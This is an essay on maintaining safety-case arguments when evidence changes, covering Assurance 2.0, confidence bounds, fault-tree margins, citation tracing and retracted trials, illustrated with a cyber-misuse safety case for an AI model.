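Bloomfield and Rushby try to bring safety arguments closer to proof while accepting that they are not proofs. In many existing cases, the claims at the bottom of a step suggest the claim above but do not guarantee it. Under Assurance 2.0, they should guarantee it wherever possible. Safety-case writers usually achieve this by adding a side claim that states what the step assumes. Bloomfield and Rushby's example concludes that a test process is sound because the oracle and the procedure are sound and the engineers tested the actual software. The side claim is that nothing else could make the process unsound, and it needs evidence of its own.

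A side claim helps with tracing because it turns a doubt about a step into a doubt about a named claim. It does the same job as S3, the assumption about professionals that de Kleer's method added to the step from E3 to G1. If we discovered that the professionals could manage without M, we would put a cross over S3.

Early in a project, an author may not know what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that tools could insert an unsupported side claim meaning "something missing here". Much like Lean's "sorry", this claim lets the work continue and keeps the gap visible.

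The evidence makes the premises only plausible, so the conclusions are only plausible too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore set a standard called indefeasibility. The people responsible must have dealt with every doubt they found, and must have no credible remaining doubt that would change the conclusion. They deliberately search for defeaters, for example by building a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false, and they record what they find. Small doubts can remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

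*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse. The case claims that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day, but the evidence for this claim faces a defeater. The developer must defeat the defeater, mitigate it, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. The paper assumes, for illustration, that the doubt is minor and concerns only how quickly monitoring detects attacks. It notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set their own thresholds for sufficient confidence.

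Accepted doubts also need links to the evidence that justified accepting them. A day's delay in detection might be minor if M fails every test attack but serious if it succeeds in one out of five. If the record does not show that accepting the delay relied on E1, nobody will reopen that decision when E1 changes.

### The case for writing the argument in logic

Some researchers want to translate the argument into symbols that a program can check. In papers from 2010 and 2013, which Graydon discusses, John Rushby proposed doing this for the parts of a safety case that allow it. Experts would still review the evidence and record their approval as axioms, and a proof checker would verify the reasoning from those axioms. This would leave the experts more time for questions that need it. Rushby also suggested that reviewers could remove an assumption and see how the proof fails, which would amount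 to automatic change-impact analysis.

Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) also describe machine-checked logic as a proposed remedy for fallacies in safety cases, but they acknowledge that the cases are mainly for people to read.

Murphy and colleagues argue most directly from maintenance, since a program can retest their templates after a change. One template supports the claim that a system always reaches a safe state after an alarm with three subclaims: the formal specification expresses the intended property, the model checker found no violation, and a pass from the checker rules out violations.

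Their other reason is scale. A product line is a family of systems that share optional features, and n features can give up to 2ⁿ products, so ten could mean 1,024 safety cases. Murphy and colleagues instead keep a single case and label each claim with the combinations of features to which it applies. They adapt each analysis to run on the whole family at once. The adapted analysis is correct if, for every valid combination, it gives the same result as the original would for that product alone. They used Lean to check their framework for building such cases.

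### Graydon's objection

Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formalisation. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument, and none had substantial evidence for this. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

A proof checker can find faults of form, such as a conclusion that also appears as a premise, but it cannot check what the symbols mean. Graydon shows this with a short program containing three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and whatever is true of a type of thing is true of its members. The program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but the premises use "bank" in two senses.

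The faults that reviewers find in practice seem to be of this second sort. An earlier review of three real safety arguments recorded 45 fallacies of seven types. In 16 of these, the largest group, the reasons were not appropriate to the claim, and 10 involved misleading language. According to Graydon, none of the seven types is strictly formal. Formalisation might move such errors into the premises, where people would still have to find them, and they could not do this by looking at the premises alone. For example, an execution time measured without interruptions might be a good premise until another part of the argument applies it to a system that has interruptions.

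Formalisation also has drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not read symbolic logic, and if they misunderstand the argument, the system could become less safe. Graydon suggests experiments to measure these effects, including one that compares how long assessors take to judge evidence, and how much they agree, with and without formalisation.

His count of fallacies is a good reply to the claim that proof checkers would catch the usual mistakes. It is less relevant to using proof checkers in maintenance, where the aim is to find what a change affects in an argument that people have already accepted. His stronger point about maintenance is that Rushby does not explain how deleting a premise helps when the error is a matter of degree. The corrected E1 is such a case, and deleting it, like withdrawing it from one of de Kleer's labels, takes no account of degree.

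Murphy and colleagues' later work does not settle the dispute, because their demonstration did not measure whether engineers miss fewer effects with the method. They also assume in their definitions that someone can always decide, by hand or automatically, whether evidence is adequate for a claim. In the alarm template, the checker's output supports one of the three subclaims and expert opinion supports the other two.

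### Which parts of a case an engineer can treat as proof

Some parts of the example case are exact. A program can check the refusal rate in E2 against the rate that G2 requires and compare version numbers. Properties of software can also be exact. The developer might prove from the interface's code that no request reaches M without passing through filter 2.0. The proof's core would then show which edits to the code leave the result intact, and a program could dismiss those edits without human review.

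The step from G1 and G2 to G0 can be written as a proof if the author adds a side claim that G1 and G2 together make the added risk acceptably small. A program could then report that G0 has lost its support whenever G1 or G2 is withdrawn. The side claim would contain all the judgement, and an engineer would have to reconsider it whenever the margins behind G1 and G2 changed.

The steps from E1 and E3 to G1 are not proofs, and neither is the step from 400 sample requests to the requests that attackers will send. The same goes for A1 and for any claim that the developer has thought of every serious route to an attack. In all these cases, even if the premise is unchanged, the engineer has to ask before they stop tracing whether anything new counts against the conclusion or the step, and write down the answer.

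Even the provable parts of a safety argument need a person to check that the formal statements match the real system. According to Lean's documentation, its strictest checks cannot rule out human error in the statement of a theorem. If the developer opened a second route to M that the formal model of the interface left out, the proof about filter 2.0 would remain valid, but some requests would reach M unfiltered.

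## Judging whether a weakened claim still stands

Most steps in a safety argument are not proofs, so an engineer reviewing a flagged claim has to judge how much support it has left. A claim is unaffected if its support is as good as before. It is weakened if its support is worse but still meets what the claim requires, and it fails if the remaining support does not meet that requirement. A failed claim may still be true, but the developer can no longer rely on it.

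The difference between a weakened claim and a failed one depends on the safety margin, which an engineer can calculate for some claims.

### The scoring bug in numbers

The corrected E1 records 2 successes in 10 attempts, an observed rate of 20%, and G1 requires a rate under 30%. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of M's long-run success rate. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have two or fewer successes in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

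An upper confidence bound allows for this uncertainty. The one-sided 95% bound is the success rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 5%. At any higher rate, such a result would be even less likely. For k successes in n attempts, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. With no successes in 10 attempts, only the first term remains:

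(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.259

With 2 successes there are three terms:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.507

The original E1 supported G1 because its upper bound of about 26% was below 30%. The corrected E1 is compatible with success rates up to about 51%, so it no longer supports G1. The 95% confidence level is a convention, but the developer would have to lower it to about 61% for the corrected result to support "under 30%".

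| Attempts | Successes | Upper bound | Supports "under 30%"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 39.4% | No |
| 10 | 2 | 50.7% | No |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | Yes |
| 30 | 2 | 19.5% | Yes |
| 30 | 4 | 28.0% | Yes |
| 30 | 5 | 31.9% | No |

With ten attempts, a single mis-scored success is enough to remove the support for G1. A change from 0 to 2 successes in 30 attempts would weaken the evidence but leave enough margin to support G1. But a larger test gives less protection against a recurring bug. If the scorer missed successes at the same rate in 30 attempts as it did in 10, it would miss six, and the corrected bound would be about 36%.

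These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that M has the same chance of success in each. Suppose the developer ran five attempts on each of two servers, and a fault on a server would make all five attempts on it fail. In the worst case, the ten attempts would provide no more evidence than two, and the bound for 0 successes in 2 attempts is about 78%.

The same method shows that E2's margin is smaller than it seems. Two misses in 400 requests give an observed refusal rate of 99.5%, but the 95% lower bound is about 98.4%, only 0.4 percentage points above the required 98%. A third miss would leave the bound just above 98%, and a fourth would take it below. The calculation also assumes that the 400 requests are a random sample of what attackers would ask, which they are not.

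### How much worse a component can get

Engineers can also work out in advance how far each part of a system could deteriorate before a claim fails. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat do this in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, using a fault tree for the wheel brakes of a hypothetical aircraft. Faults in the control unit that sends the braking commands must not cause those commands to be lost on 33 or more flights per million. The rate calculated from the fault tree is about 1.5 per million, so it could rise by about 31.5 per million before reaching the limit.

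The analysis begins with the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the loss. Some contain a single failure, such as the validity monitor wrongly reporting a fault. Others contain two, because the control unit has two channels, each with its own electronics and power supply, and one can take over from the other.

The engineer then raises the failure probability of one event, while holding the others fixed, until the total reaches the limit. An event's sensitivity is its largest allowable increase divided by its current probability, so the event with the lowest figure is the most sensitive. The validity monitor is the most sensitive event, and its failure probability can rise from 0.8 to about 32.3 per million, roughly 40 times its current value. A power supply now fails on 67.5 flights per million, and that rate could rise to about 14% of all flights before the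 total reaches the limit, because losing the commands also requires a second failure.

These allowances hold only if nothing else changes. Jaradat and Bate's *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases* considers what happens when engineers replace both power supplies with a less reliable model.

| Failures of each supply, per million flights | Loss of braking commands, per million flights | Below the limit of 33? |
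|---|---|---|
| 67.5 (current model) | 1.5 | Yes |
| 300 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 28.1 | Yes |
| 6,000 | 39.4 | No |

(The paper prints 1.646 for the second row, but its formula gives 1.664.) If both supplies change together, the same formula gives a limit of about 5,450 failures per million flights, or roughly 0.5%. That is about 25 times lower than the 14% failure rate allowed when only one supply changes.

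Jaradat and Bate record the allowances in "safety contracts" attached to the claims. A contract guarantees a maximum failure probability for an event, provided the events beneath it stay within stated limits and the logic of the fault tree does not change. The first replacement stays within the contracts for the two channels, so engineers need only update the descriptions and evidence about the old supply. The second breaks those contracts but fits within the overall limit by using spare margin from elsewhere in the tree. Engineers should treat the claims beneath the contract that absorbs the change as suspect. The third requires a redesign. After any accepted change, engineers recalculate the allowances, because the next change will have less margin.

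The method suits hardware because engineers can estimate a part's failure probability from historical data. Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, acknowledge that it is less useful for software, whose failure probabilities are hard to quantify. A software fault is present in every copy and appears whenever an input triggers it, so engineers can't estimate its probability by counting failures among independent parts. Jaradat and Bate planned to extend the method to execution times. All three papers use the same hypothetical brakes as their example and leave case studies for later, so they show that the arithmetic works but not that the method saves effort on a real project.

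M's developer has no fault tree but can still ask how many adverse results each test could tolerate. The original E1 could tolerate none, and E2 can tolerate one more miss. As with the power supplies, these margins apply to one change at a time. A fault in the harness that both tests share could use up both margins at once.

Claims with a margin can also stop a change from spreading. Jaradat and colleagues credit Kelly with the idea of placing broad claims at strategic points in an argument as "firewalls". G1 is such a claim because "under 30%" allows a range of test results. But a firewall works only if the evidence supporting it has some margin, and ten attempts provided almost none.

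### When the other leg can carry the claim

The developer offered E3, the trial with professionals, as sufficient support for G1 on its own. E3 is enough to support G1 without E1 if the bug did not affect the trial and the trial would probably have turned out differently had M's success rate been 30% or more. The first condition holds because the trial did not use the faulty scorer. The second is doubtful because the trial measured how far people got with M's help, and the case includes no method for converting that into the rate at which M succeeds alone.

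Because both legs rely on A1, the argument cannot justify more confidence in G1 than the developer has in A1, however good the trial was.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much confidence a second leg adds in a simplified example. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. One leg consists of 4,602 tests without a failure, the number that would give 99% confidence under simpler assumptions. This leg relies on the oracle that judges the test results. The other leg is a formal verification of the system against its specification, and relies on the specification being correct.

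Littlewood and Wright link these elements in a Bayesian network, a model that updates the probability of each statement as evidence arrives. They measure doubt, the probability that the claim is false given the evidence. In their most favourable numerical example, doubt is 0.12 with either leg alone and 0.045 with both. The second leg reduces doubt considerably, but not to the 0.014 obtained by multiplying the two doubts as if the legs were independent.

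Even this result depends on favourable starting beliefs. The expert in the example gives the oracle a 38% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, but 71% if the specification is wrong, so the two legs tend not to be weak at the same time. Littlewood and Wright expect that in practice doubt about the specification will instead increase doubt about the oracle.

In another example, the two doubts tend to occur together. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both together leave 0.062, so adding verification to the tests reduces the doubt only slightly. If the two doubts were independent and every other figure stayed the same, the combined doubt would fall to about 0.03. The association between the assumptions therefore roughly doubles the remaining doubt. E1 and E3 are in a worse position because they share the same assumption.

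A second leg can even reduce confidence in a claim. In one example, confidence starts at 80.0%. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and successful testing alone raises it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The model assumes that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that verification against a wrong specification always succeeds, so a long run of good results also raises the suspicion that the oracle or the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright doubt that experts would hold all the beliefs needed to produce this result, and they take no position on whether it occurs in real assessments.

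The corrected E1 raises a similar doubt about E3. When M appeared never to succeed, that seemed to explain why professionals got no further with it. Now that M has succeeded twice in ten attempts, the lack of any benefit needs another explanation. Perhaps too few people took part, or they could already do the task. The trial's data are unchanged, but the reassuring interpretation of them is less credible.

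### Calculating confidence for the whole argument

Some researchers propose calculating confidence in every claim in a safety case. An analyst scores how well each evidence item supports its claim, and a formula combines the scores step by step up to the top claim. After a change, the analyst would update the affected scores and recalculate.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviews twelve techniques. Five use Bayesian networks. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which let an analyst distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The last takes a weighted average of the scores beneath each claim. Graydon and Holloway tried to build a counterexample to each technique, usually by modifying its inventors' own example, and succeeded with nine.

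In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and the technique gives the top claim a score of 0.801 when the evidence for all of them is good. When the evidence for one hazard becomes very poor (0.05 in favour and 0.90 against), the top score falls only to 0.765. The technique still accepts the claim, because good evidence about the other hazards masks the problem. If the analyst then lists 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, the score falls to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

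In another example, when the analyst's confidence that engineers have identified all the hazards falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system is safe falls from 90% to 86%.

These failures matter even if the analyst uses the scores only to compare the case before and after a change. A fall from 0.801 to 0.765 looks like a slight weakening, even though a hazard has lost its support. Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has a trustworthy source for the input scores, and that most of the techniques come with no explanation of what score would justify putting a system into service.

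Graydon and Holloway argue that only empirical studies could establish that a technique is accurate in most cases despite a few strange results. They add that a systematic method can still be wrong, so being systematic does not by itself make it better than unaided judgement. They also warn that people may trust a precise figure more than they should. The evidence they found was weak. One team had tested its technique on 31 master's students, apparently using the same data to set the formula and to check it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate.

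Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method that they say avoids the counterexamples. It takes account of how far the subclaims depend on one another and uses standard results such as Fréchet bounds, which hold whatever the dependence. If a claim needs n subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them are true lies between

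1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] and the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The lower limit is one minus the sum of the doubts, or zero if the sum exceeds 1. The upper limit prevents strong evidence elsewhere from masking a weak claim. If a hazard has only a 5% chance of being under control, the top claim has at most a 5% chance of being true. Fréchet bounds also apply to argument legs. If two legs each have a 12% chance of being unsound and nobody knows how they are related, the chance that both are unsound could be as high as 12%, so the second leg is not guaranteed to reduce the doubt.

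If a claim depends on twenty subclaims, each held with 95% confidence, the doubts add up to 100%, so the lower limit on the chance that all the subclaims are true is zero. Even if they are independent, that chance is only 36%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a similar difficulty with claims that must all hold, and suggests that diverse lines of argument might help. Littlewood and Wright's figures show that the benefit would depend on how diverse those arguments were.

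Even with better formulas, people would still have to supply the probabilities, so the objection about inputs remains. A more modest use seems easier to defend, in which an engineer could use the calculations to find out which doubts matter most and then investigate them directly. Slides from NCC Group (2024) describe the purpose of such calculations as exploring assessments and trade-offs, not delivering verdicts.

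### Claims without a defensible number

Any probability assigned to E3, A1 and many other parts of a safety case would be a guess, but an engineer can still judge them in a disciplined way. The following procedure applies the lessons above, although nobody has tested it in a trial.

1. Write down what the claim has to establish and the weakest evidence that would be enough. Use the original reviewers' standard if they recorded one. Someone who sets the standard after seeing the new result may set it where the result passes.
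2. Describe exactly how the evidence has changed. "M completed two attacks that we had recorded as failures" is useful, but "confidence is slightly lower" is not.
3. Ask how surprising the present evidence would be if the claim were false. If it would not be surprising, the evidence gives the claim little support.
4. Set the damaged evidence aside and judge what remains. List everything that the remaining evidence shares with what was lost, including assumptions, tools and people.
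5. Show the present evidence to a reviewer who did not approve the original case, and ask for a decision before revealing the earlier one.
6. Mark the claim as unaffected, weakened or failed, with the reason. Compare the evidence with the version that reviewers first approved, not only with the latest one. If the reviewers cannot agree, treat the claim as failed until they do.

G1 requires, at minimum, a trial in which a model with a 30% success rate would visibly have helped the professionals. Such a trial needs enough participants, a task they could not already do, and serious use of M. The example case doesn't record whether the trial met any of these conditions, and the corrected E1 gives a new reason to doubt that it did. Unless the trial's own records show that it met them, the engineer should mark G1 as failed, along with G0, which depends on it.

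G2 needs a separate judgement. It is unaffected unless E2 used the wrong scores to choose its material. In that case, the 400 requests may leave out the methods that work best for M, and a reviewer would have to decide whether G2 is weaker or has lost its only support.

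## Finding the affected claims when the case is written in prose

Many safety cases are long reports with no diagram to follow, and they may cite a test by number in one chapter and only allude to it in the next. Complete input manifests would make much of the search for affected claims unnecessary, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for evidence to come with timestamps and automated traceability to earlier versions. Without such records, an engineer has to search the text for weakened claims before judging them.

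### Searching the report

The procedure below starts from one changed item, such as a test report. Researchers who trace errors through scientific papers use similar steps, but the procedure as a whole has not been tested on a safety case.

1. List every name the authors might use for the item, and every form its result could take. A result of 0 in 10 might appear as "none", "never", "0%" or "consistently failed".
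2. Search for direct citations, including those in tables, footnotes and annexes.
3. Search for passages that restate the result without citing it.
4. Read the conclusions and summaries for statements that use the item's number or wording. Include figures that someone calculated from it, such as the 26% upper bound from the original E1.
5. Ask of each passage whether it would survive if the item did not exist. If the item has a corrected version, put the new result in its place and ask again.
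6. Treat each passage that does not survive as a changed item, and search for whatever relies on it.
7. Have a second reader repeat a sample of the work without seeing the first reader's answers.

Step 5 has two questions because a corrected result can weaken the case more than a missing one. A claim that rests on E3 alone would still be supported if E1 were removed, but M's two successful attacks might be a reason to doubt the claim.

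The second reader in step 7 shows how far the answers depend on who is reading. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, a study of biomedical citations, one researcher did most of the work of classifying 722 passages by their purpose in citing a paper known to be retracted. A graduate student who had not helped to design the categories then classified 100 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63, which the study describes as fair. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

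κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters when most passages are unaffected. If two readers each flag 10% of passages at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Actual agreement of 90% sounds impressive, but kappa is then only 0.44.

The student's sample included only passages that the researchers had already found, so it could not show what they had missed. The second reader of a safety report should therefore also get passages that the first reader did not flag. Even then, a small sample offers limited reassurance. If the second reader checks 60 randomly chosen unflagged paragraphs and finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed paragraphs is nearly 5%. In a report with 600 unflagged paragraphs, almost 30 could still be affected.

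### The procedure on a short report

Suppose the developer of M had written the example case as a paragraph, with the sentences numbered here for reference:

> (1) M failed the test attack in all ten attempts (Test Report 7). (2) Ten failures in a row would be unlikely if M could succeed 30% of the time. (3) Professionals got no further with M than without it, as one would expect of a model that cannot complete the attack alone. (4) We tested the safeguards with the harness described in Test Report 7. (5) We based 400 harmful requests on the methods M had tried, and the safeguards refused 398 of them. (6) Because M has shown no ability to carry out an attack, the few requests that get through should do little harm. (7) Releasing M therefore adds an acceptably small risk of serious cyberattack.

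Test Report 7 is E1, and its corrected result is 2 successes in 10 attempts.

| Sentence | How the engineer finds it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct citation | No, M succeeded twice |
| 2 | Restates the result | No, there were not ten failures |
| 3 | Uses the wording "cannot complete the attack" | The trial result survives, but the explanation for it does not |
| 4 | Direct citation | Yes, the bug was in the scorer, not the harness |
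| 5 | Refers to M's attempts without a citation | The count survives, but someone must ask whether the authors used the wrong scores to choose the requests |
| 6 | Uses the wording "no ability" | No, its reason is false |
| 7 | Concludes from the sentences above | No, unless the trial alone can support the claim about M's ability |

The prose contains two dependencies missing from the example case's original table of links. Sentence 5 includes a passing remark that the requests came from M's attempts. In sentence 6, M's supposed weakness is the excuse for the safeguards' misses, so the two branches of the argument are connected. An engineer who has a diagram should still read the report behind it.

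Precision is the share of a search's flagged passages that are affected, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of affected passages that the search flagged, so low recall means many missed impacts. Five sentences are affected, leaving aside sentence 5, which is undecided. Searching only for "Test Report 7" finds sentences 1 and 4, one of which is affected, so precision is 1 in 2 and recall is 1 in 5.

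### Citations that an argument needs

Sentences 1 and 4 cite the same report, but only sentence 1 needs the result that changed. Fu and Schneider developed a way to make this distinction in scientific papers in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework* (2020). They define a keystone statement as one whose unreliability would threaten the argument for a main finding of the paper. A keystone citation supports such a statement. A citation made to honour a pioneer or to criticise earlier work is not a keystone citation.

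Fu and Schneider tried the idea on a software fault much like the scoring bug. In 2019, chemists reported that a widely used set of scripts gave different results on different operating systems, because the systems sorted files in different orders. Other chemists used the scripts to predict a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance signals. They identified an unknown compound by finding the structure whose predicted signals best matched the measured ones, so a wrong prediction could lead to a wrong identification.

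The fault report named ten papers that the fault might affect. For each paper, Fu asked whether the authors had used the scripts to calculate signals, which signals, what those signals supported, and whether unreliable numbers would undermine a main finding. Six papers were unaffected. Three of them cited the scripts' published protocol for a way of fitting a line to data, two used a stage of the protocol that came before the faulty script, and one mentioned the protocol only as an example of earlier success.

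The other four papers had used the protocol to calculate signals that supported their findings. The fault might have changed their results, depending on how their authors had run the scripts, including on which operating system. The papers didn't include these details, so Fu and Schneider could only recommend that the authors check. A manifest that recorded the operating system might have answered the question in minutes.

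The framework also covers how a cited source provides support. Sometimes the support comes from other work that the source cites, which Fu and Schneider call a pass-through citation. In their example, researchers studying Alzheimer's disease in mice justified their choice of a chemical marker for the connections between nerve cells by citing a paper whose experiments had not involved that marker. The support was in the paper's introduction, which summarised other people's work. Safety reports can likewise cite a management summary instead of the test report. A search for the test report would find the summary but not the claims that cite it, so step 6 repeats the search. Fu, Schneider and Blake (2021) examined the longer chains of dependence that such citations create in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers*.

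Ten papers are too few to establish how many false alarms the method usually removes, and one person, a chemist, did the reading. The method also starts from explicit citations, so it misses statements without one, as Fu and Schneider acknowledge. They give an example from an earlier study, in which 8 of 115 review papers made a questionable claim about iron levels in Alzheimer's disease without citing anything. Steps 3 and 4 of the procedure look for such statements, but they require much more reading.

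Fu and Schneider suggest sharing the work when there are hundreds of papers to check. A specialist would write a checklist of the ways an argument could use the faulty item, and people with less expertise would apply it. *Annotation Guide for Determining Methods Keystone Citations* (Haque, Lam and colleagues, 2022) provides such instructions for citations of methods in biomedical papers. For E1, the people who ran the test could write a checklist for deciding whether a passage relies on the scores, the transcripts or only the harness. Other staff could then sort most of the passages and ask the testers about the doubtful ones.

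### Retracted trials in medicine

The best measurements of how far a bad result can spread come from medicine. Journals retract a paper when readers can no longer rely on its findings. By then, other researchers may have included it in a systematic review, which gathers the studies on a question, and in a meta-analysis, which pools their results into one estimate. Medical associations use such reviews to write guidelines for doctors.

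In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (VITALITY Study I, *The BMJ*), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed this chain from trials to guidelines. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials, searched two databases for publications citing them, and found about 82,000 citations. Among these were 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one retracted trial. Only 312 of the trials had entered a meta-analysis in this way, but each of those had entered about 13 on average.

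The team then reproduced each meta-analysis's published result from the original data, removed the retracted trials, and repeated the calculation with the same methods. Reproducing the old result first is good practice for a safety case too, because it ensures that any difference comes from the change and not from a new way of calculating. The team reproduced the results of 3,902 of the 4,095 meta-analyses. The failures were often due to incomplete or inconsistent reporting.

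| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect changed | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% |
| Either of these changed | 20.6% |
| Both of these changed | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

(The percentages allow for the fact that one trial or review can account for many meta-analyses.)

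Nearly four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their statistical significance. A citation search would rightly have flagged all the meta-analyses as potentially affected, but by this standard most of the flags were false alarms. The standard is lenient, since an estimate can shrink by half without changing direction or losing significance.

The odds that the direction would change were about 2.6 times higher for a meta-analysis of ten studies than for one of 20 or more. An engineer with too many flagged passages to check at once could therefore start with conclusions that rest on few pieces of evidence.

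Xu and colleagues also looked for guidelines that used the most seriously affected reviews. They found 68 such reviews and 157 guideline documents that drew on them, though these documents did not necessarily give bad advice. One of the reviews compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. Its pooled result from 19 trials showed a significant difference, which disappeared when only the three unretracted trials remained. An anaesthesia guideline cited the review without using that result, but called the safety of anti-nausea drugs well established, partly because of "valid meta-analyses". All eight trials behind one of the review's comparisons of a side effect, dizziness, had been retracted. A search for a number from the review would have missed the guideline's general statement about safety, much as a search for "0 in 10" would miss sentence 6.

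The true totals are probably higher, because Xu and colleagues included only documents in English and did not trace guidelines that cited a retracted trial directly. They may also have missed reviews that list the studies they include only in supplementary files. A search of a safety report has the same weakness if it skips the annexes.

The retractions were public, but many authors did not act on them. Of the 847 reviews, 324 were published after at least one trial they included had been retracted. *Continued use of retracted papers* examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction, and about 95% gave no sign that the authors knew. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. A developer should do better, because one organisation controls the whole safety case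 and can make a named person responsible for corrections. But telling everyone in the company that E1 was wrong would not be enough.

Rechecking a conclusion is also easier in medicine, where researchers can remove a trial from a meta-analysis and recalculate the answer. No formula connects E1 to the developer's conclusion about risk. The figures from medicine therefore cannot predict how many claims in a safety case will fail, although they suggest that many flagged claims will survive.

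### Recovering links from wording

Software can help with the search. Since the early 2000s, researchers have adapted information retrieval, the technology behind search engines, to recover missing trace links. The software uses the text of one item as a query and ranks other items by how closely their wording matches it. An engineer then decides which of the suggested links are real.

Borg (2012), in *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation*, describes the main techniques. The most common one ignores word order and represents each text as a list of weights, one for each word. A typical weight is

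w = f × log(N / n)

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. In the seven-sentence report, "ten" appears in two sentences and "M" in six, so "ten" gets about eight times the weight of "M". The program then scores each pair of texts by multiplying their weights for every shared word, adding up the results, and adjusting for the length of the texts.

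This method makes predictable mistakes. When applied to the report, it ranks sentence 4, a false alarm, as the closest match to sentence 1 because both contain "Test Report 7". Sentence 6 depends heavily on the result in sentence 1 but scores less than a tenth as high as sentence 4, because the only words it shares with sentence 1 are "M", "the" and "attack". A refinement called latent semantic indexing groups words that tend to occur in the same texts, which can help when authors use different words for the same thing. It still measures similarity of subject, and two passages can be about the same subject without either depending on the other.

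Borg reviewed earlier evaluations of these tools and found that most had used small datasets, often from student projects. In a survey he helped to run, most traceability researchers considered student material only partly representative of industrial material. His own experiments with industrial documents confirmed that accuracy depends strongly on the dataset, so precision or recall measured on one project is a poor predictor for the next. He also tested whether better tool output helped engineers trace links more accurately, but the results were inconclusive. This comparison matters most for a safety case, because an engineer who trusts a ranked list may not look for affected claims outside it.

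### Language models that extract or check arguments

Language models can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, so they might find sentence 6 where a word-matching program would not. An engineer could ask a model to list the passages that depend on a changed result, or to turn a prose report into a diagram and then trace the change through the diagram.

Published tests of language models have mostly covered tasks other than change-impact analysis. In a survey for NASA, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance cases. The works proposed using the models to write arguments, suggest defeaters, and translate arguments into formal notation, but not to find the effects of a change. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models on change-impact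 analysis of real safety cases.

Eight of the 14 works described a test of the model's performance. Some tests covered notation, which the model could have learned from online manuals. Others checked whether it could reproduce something people had written. In one, researchers had a model look for defeaters of each of 58 statements from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. People then compared its answers with the existing defeaters, and the researchers reported that it had fully identified more than half of them. Graydon and Lehman object that the published examples were small and academic, and that they may have been in the models' training data. They conclude that none of the studies demonstrated that the tools work. They also point out that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people supervise one.

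The closest study to the problem of recovering links is Ikhwantri and Marijan's *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026). They collected 46 assurance arguments written by people and 217 generated by language models. Of the human-written arguments, 39 concerned individual safety requirements for drones, and the other seven each covered a whole product.

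The researchers first compared arguments generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the human versions for the same products. The generated arguments had no links, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to add them.

| Source of the arguments | Precision of links | Recall of links |
|---|---|---|
| First set (two human-written cases) | 20% | 17% |
| Second set (five human-written cases) | 49% | 53% |

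GPT-4o did better at supplying the elements than the links, apparently recovering 99% of the elements in the first set and 75% in the second. But Ikhwantri and Marijan paired elements by similarity without stating a minimum similarity, and the average similarity of the texts was very low, so the high figures may mostly reflect that GPT-4o produced enough elements to pair. The low figures for links are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o was composing an argument rather than extracting one from a report, and two sound arguments for the same claim can have different links.

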